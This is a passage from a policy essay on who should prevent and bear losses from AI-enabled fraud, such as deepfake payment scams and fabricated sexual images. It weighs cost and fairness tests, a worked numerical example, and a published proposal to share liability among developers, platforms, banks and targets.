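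How the efforts of different parties combine also matters. Anderson and Moore compare three ways of defending a medieval city. If each family guards a stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If two champions settle the war in single combat, only the best knight matters. In a war of attrition, everybody's effort counts.

Developers are like the families on the wall, because an attacker needs only one permissive tool. Suppose there are ten voice-cloning services and each has a 90% chance of having a good consent check. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it falls as more services open. Stopping a payment is more like single combat, because the chief executive's office, the second approver or the bank can each stop the fraud alone by making a real check. The wall comparison slightly exaggerates how weak developers' safeguards are, since some attackers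 will give up before they find the worst tool.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an institution expects to lose 100 units a year to AI-enabled fraud. Its own checks cost 20 and prevent 60 of those losses, leaving 40. A developer could add safeguards for 10 that would prevent 15% of the remaining losses, or 6. The safeguards would not be worth adding for this institution alone, because they would cost more than they save.

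If there is a second, identical institution, the developer still spends 10, but the safeguards protect both and avert losses of 12, so they are worth having. The totals in the table are the cost of prevention plus the remaining losses.

| Total cost | One institution | Two institutions | Ten institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Developer's safeguards only | 95 | 180 | 860 |
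| Institutions' checks only | 60 | 120 | 600 |
| Both | 64 | 118 | 550 |

The institutions' checks provide most of the benefit in every column. But with two or more institutions, the best arrangement is for both sides to act, which a search for a single cheapest avoider would miss.

The developer won't take on the burden voluntarily, because it would spend 10 and save itself nothing. Neither institution would pay the developer 10 to save 6. Both would gain if they paid 5 each, but each would rather let the other pay. With thousands of institutions and several developers, private agreement is unworkable, so somebody has to impose a rule.

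In this example, making the developer pay for every loss would be a mistake, because an institution with a guaranteed refund has no reason to spend 20 on checks. If both institutions dropped their checks, the total cost would rise from 118 to 180. A better rule would refund an institution only if it had made its checks and the developer had neglected its safeguards. This would give institutions a reason to make their checks and the developer a reason to maintain its safeguards.

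Attackers may respond by switching to open-weight tools. If half of those whom the safeguards would have stopped do so, the saving for two institutions falls from 12 to 6, and the safeguards are again not worth their cost of 10. For two institutions, they are worthwhile only if fewer than one in six attackers switch. For ten institutions, they remain worthwhile until five in six switch. If all of these attackers switch, the safeguards save nothing, however many institutions there are.

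A widely used service protects far more than ten institutions, so inexpensive safeguards can be justified even if they stop only a small share of attacks. That assumes the cost stays at 10. Writing the software may cost the same however many institutions it protects, but the total delay grows with the number of honest customers. The 15% is also probably too high for the attacks that matter most, because anyone who can get past a hospital's own checks can probably find another tool.

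### Causing the risk, profiting from it and affording it

Some people object to deciding by cost at all, because they think it lets a company shift the costs of a risky business onto innocent strangers whenever that makes the total cost lower. They would instead ask who caused the risk, who profits from it, or who can afford to deal with it.

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) assesses responsibility for causing a risk by comparing the risks that the two sides impose on each other and considering possible excuses. Two aeroplanes flying near each other impose similar risks, but an aeroplane flying over a house imposes a risk that the household does not return, so the aeroplane's owner should pay if it falls on the roof. A developer that releases a voice cloner is in a similar position to that owner, because the hospital poses no comparable danger to the developer.

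The comparison with an aeroplane that damages a roof is imperfect because that damage involves no criminal. Telephones and email also make fraud easier, but few people would hold their makers liable for it. It seems fairer to weigh how much a product adds to the danger against its honest uses. An app made to undress people in photographs does badly on that measure, while a general speech model does much better.

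The profit test also supports charging developers for some of the loss, though usually not all of it. If the hospital's attacker paid £20 for a month's subscription, the developer gained £20 from the crime. It gains more from selling an easily misused product to everybody, which is a reason for it to fund safeguards from that income. A developer that gives its model away may have no such income. The hospital also benefits from some of the arrangements that fraudsters exploit, such as same-day payments.

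Ability to pay is the least useful of the three tests for assigning work. A poor school may be able to stop a fraud with one telephone call when a rich company cannot prevent it. The test is more useful for deciding who should fund the work or absorb a loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

### A fraudulent payment

For payments, the cost test clearly puts the burden on the targeted institution. Calling the requester back takes about five minutes and works against a cloned voice, a forged email or a human mimic. No AI developer has a comparable safeguard, and an encrypted messaging service may have no access to the request. The bank and the phone company are the next best placed to prevent the fraud. The bank can hold a first payment to a new account, and the phone company can stop a thief from hijacking the number the clerk calls.

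The hospital did nothing to create the danger, so fairness is a reason not to give it the work of preventing these frauds. But the work is a small burden, and most of the frauds would go unprevented if the hospital didn't do it. Fairness matters more in deciding who bears the losses that remain after the hospital has made its checks. There seems to be little reason for the hospital to bear all of a loss that occurred because a phone company gave the hospital chief executive's number to a thief.

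The target can also stop a fraudulent password reset at the lowest cost, but the law has to put more pressure on it in this case because patients bear much of the harm.

### A fabricated sexual image

A target can refuse to send money but cannot stop a stranger from making an image. If a school takes a teacher's photograph off its website, the attacker can use one from LinkedIn. The school's duties therefore mostly begin after the threat arrives.

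The developer of an online image generator is much better placed. It can refuse the request, as Google's and OpenAI's chatbots did when NPR asked them to put a real person in a bikini. It can also check the picture before the user sees it. Honest users lose little, because few people have a good reason to make sexual images of someone who has not agreed. Once the image is public, the platform hosting it is the only party that can remove it quickly.

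The fairness tests and the cost test give the same result here. The teacher whose face is used imposes no risk on anyone. If Virginia is right that xAI marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users, the company also sought to profit from the feature that created the danger. Prevention is also more valuable here than in a payment case, because a refund cannot undo publication.

This division doesn't work when the attacker runs an open-weight model at home and emails the result to the teacher, because no company sees the request and no platform has anything to remove. The police then have to do most of the work, and the school does the rest. But many offenders use whichever popular tool is easiest, so regulators would do better to start with the most permissive of those tools than to press careful developers for small improvements.

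| | Fraudulent payment | Fabricated sexual image |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Makes call-backs and protects staff who insist on them | Supports the victim and reports the threat |
| Bank or phone company | Holds suspicious payments and prevents number hijacking | Preserves payment or call records for the police |
| Platform | Acts on reports of impostors | Removes the image and its copies at its own expense |
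| Developer | Checks consent before cloning and answers investigators | Refuses to make the image and filters training data |
| State | Pursues money and suspects abroad | Enforces removal, funds helplines and pursues offenders |

### A proposal to share liability for deepfake scams

Lui, of Liverpool John Moores University, and Miglionico, of the University of Reading, have written the most detailed proposal for sharing liability. They want developers of deepfake software and social media platforms to get a licence before deploying their software. A company that failed to manage the risk of misuse would be liable in negligence. Developers would need to verify consent before processing an identifiable person's face or voice, and platforms would need to check that anyone advertising investments has a regulator's authorisation. After a scam, each party's share of the loss would depend on its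 duties and contribution, decided case by case.

The proposal fits the frauds it is mainly meant to address. In June 2024, scammers used a deepfake of Elon Musk on YouTube to take $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours. They had taken over channels with many subscribers and made them look like Tesla's. YouTube hosted the video and could see the channels change, so it makes sense to ask what it should have done.

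The proposal fits the hospital much less well. Lui and Miglionico exclude WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal from their analysis because they are largely unregulated, and note that the Arup fraud involved no social media platform. The criminals in the Fideuram, Ferrari and WPP cases all used WhatsApp. For attacks like these, the proposal leaves only the criminal and the developer, and nobody can trace either.

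Lui and Miglionico admit that identifying the parties is the more fundamental difficulty, and that the victim would have the "onerous burden" of proving what went wrong and where. Suppose the hospital has a 10% chance of learning which tool the attacker used and, if it does, a 50% chance of winning 20% of its £180,000. A win would bring £36,000, but the expected recovery is only £1,800, which would not pay for the lawyer. The developer's expected liability is also £1,800, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to change its product.

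Deciding shares case by case adds to the uncertainty, because a developer can't tell in advance whether skipping a consent check will cost it 5% of a loss or 50%. But the exact percentages may matter less than they seem to. Posner rejects Calabresi's belief that people behave differently when damages are divided than when one side pays everything. If the law is clear about what care each side must take, each can avoid liability by taking it, and will as long as its share of the loss would cost more than the precaution. The proposal would therefore be better if it focused less on shares and more on a short list of duties, as Singapore's framework for phishing losses does.

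Lui and Miglionico also rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, under which a producer can be liable for defective software even if it was not careless. They think the directive would hold makers of deepfake software accountable for victims' losses. That seems wrong when the victim is an institution, because the directive compensates individuals for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. It does not cover money that a company or hospital sends to a fraudster. A teacher made ill by a fabricated image might have a claim if she could identify the product and persuade a court that it was defective.

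Calling a developer grossly negligent for not using digital forensic techniques goes too far. Those techniques include watermarks, which a telephone line can damage and an attacker can sometimes remove. A developer that skips a precaution of doubtful value may be unwise, but gross negligence should mean something much worse.

### Blocking honest users

A platform that must pay for the frauds it misses, but not for the harm to honest people it blocks, will block too many honest people. Suppose a missed impostor costs the platform £5,000 and a wrongly closed account costs it £5 in lost revenue. The platform saves money by closing any account with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an impostor. Among accounts near that threshold, it would close roughly a thousand honest ones for each fraudulent one.

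Developers liable for cloned voices would also be tempted to take the safest course and stop offering them, including to people who have lost their speech. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by limiting liability to specific failures, such as ignoring a report, and by giving users a quick way to appeal to a person.

Warnings are less restrictive than blocking, but they have drawbacks too. Lui and Miglionico suggest a pop-up when a message contains phrases such as "send money", but finance staff would see it many times a day. They also cite experiments by Ternovski and colleagues in which general warnings about deepfakes made people distrust real videos and did not help them spot fake ones.

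### Keeping open-weight models available

If developers had to pay for all the harm strangers did with a published model, those with money to lose would probably stop publishing. Copies of existing models would remain available, and developers whom no court can reach could keep publishing. Honest users would lose most. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight speech model on its own computers instead of sending patient recordings to an outside company.

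Lui and Miglionico list open-sourcing among the ways to let outsiders test a model for dangers, which fits poorly with their licensing scheme. They suggest that a licence could work for software with both honest and criminal uses if regulators imposed safeguards on the developer, but this works only while the developer still controls the software.

A narrower duty would cover only the developer's decisions before releasing a model. It could require the developer to test for obvious misuse and remove sexual images from the training data. A developer that had done so would not be liable for what a stranger did with the model afterwards. This would help most with images, because filtering the training data does little to prevent voice cloning.

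### Careless targets

Refunds could make targets careless, as the bank-card example suggests. Posner points to workers' compensation, which pays injured employees whether or not anyone was at fault. He thinks it is unclear whether the system changed the number of accidents, and says it may have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful.

The size of the refund affects whether an institution keeps making its own checks. In the numerical example, the checks cost 20 and avert losses of 60. If someone refunds half of every loss, the checks still save the institution 30, so it will continue to make them. The checks cost more than they save only when refunds exceed two-thirds of the loss. British experience is mildly reassuring, since the value of scams fell after refunds became compulsory, though banks were also adding precautions at the time.

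Lawmakers can also require quick refunds for victims without excusing carelessness. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish bank customer who typed her login details into a fake website and lost about €700. The court ruled in October that the bank had to refund her immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. The bank could then try to recover the money, but it would have to prove gross negligence. The ruling covers only payments that the customer did not authorise, so it would not help the hospital. Refunding first and settling fault later would suit a charity that needs its money back to pay wages this month, although the charity might have to return the refund.

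### Institutions that cannot pay

A village school cannot buy the protection that a bank can, and sharing the cost with other schools only partly solves this. Suppose a group of schools hires a fraud officer for £40,000 a year. If each school has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing £8,000, its expected loss is £40 a year. Even if the officer stopped every fraud, the group would need 1,000 schools to break even.

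Software that a bank already runs would be more help. Once a bank can hold first payments to new accounts, switching the hold on for another small customer costs almost nothing. The bank could turn the hold on by default and let the school turn it off. The school would still need to ring its suppliers back, but it would no longer depend entirely on a busy bursar remembering to.

Some losses would still occur, and £8,000 hurts a school far more than it hurts a platform or a developer. A levy on large platforms and commercial AI developers could finance a fund to reimburse victims without anyone having to identify the attacker's tool. Lui and Miglionico cite a similar proposal for securities markets, in which trading venues would contribute to a fund for claims that one of them could not pay.

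A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same rate. Omri Ben-Shahar has proposed setting a party's share of liability according to a safety score, and a levy could likewise charge a lower rate to developers whose consent checks pass independent tests. Developers who give their models away would still pay little or nothing. To keep schools careful, the fund could reimburse half of a loss automatically and the rest only if the bursar had made the call-back.
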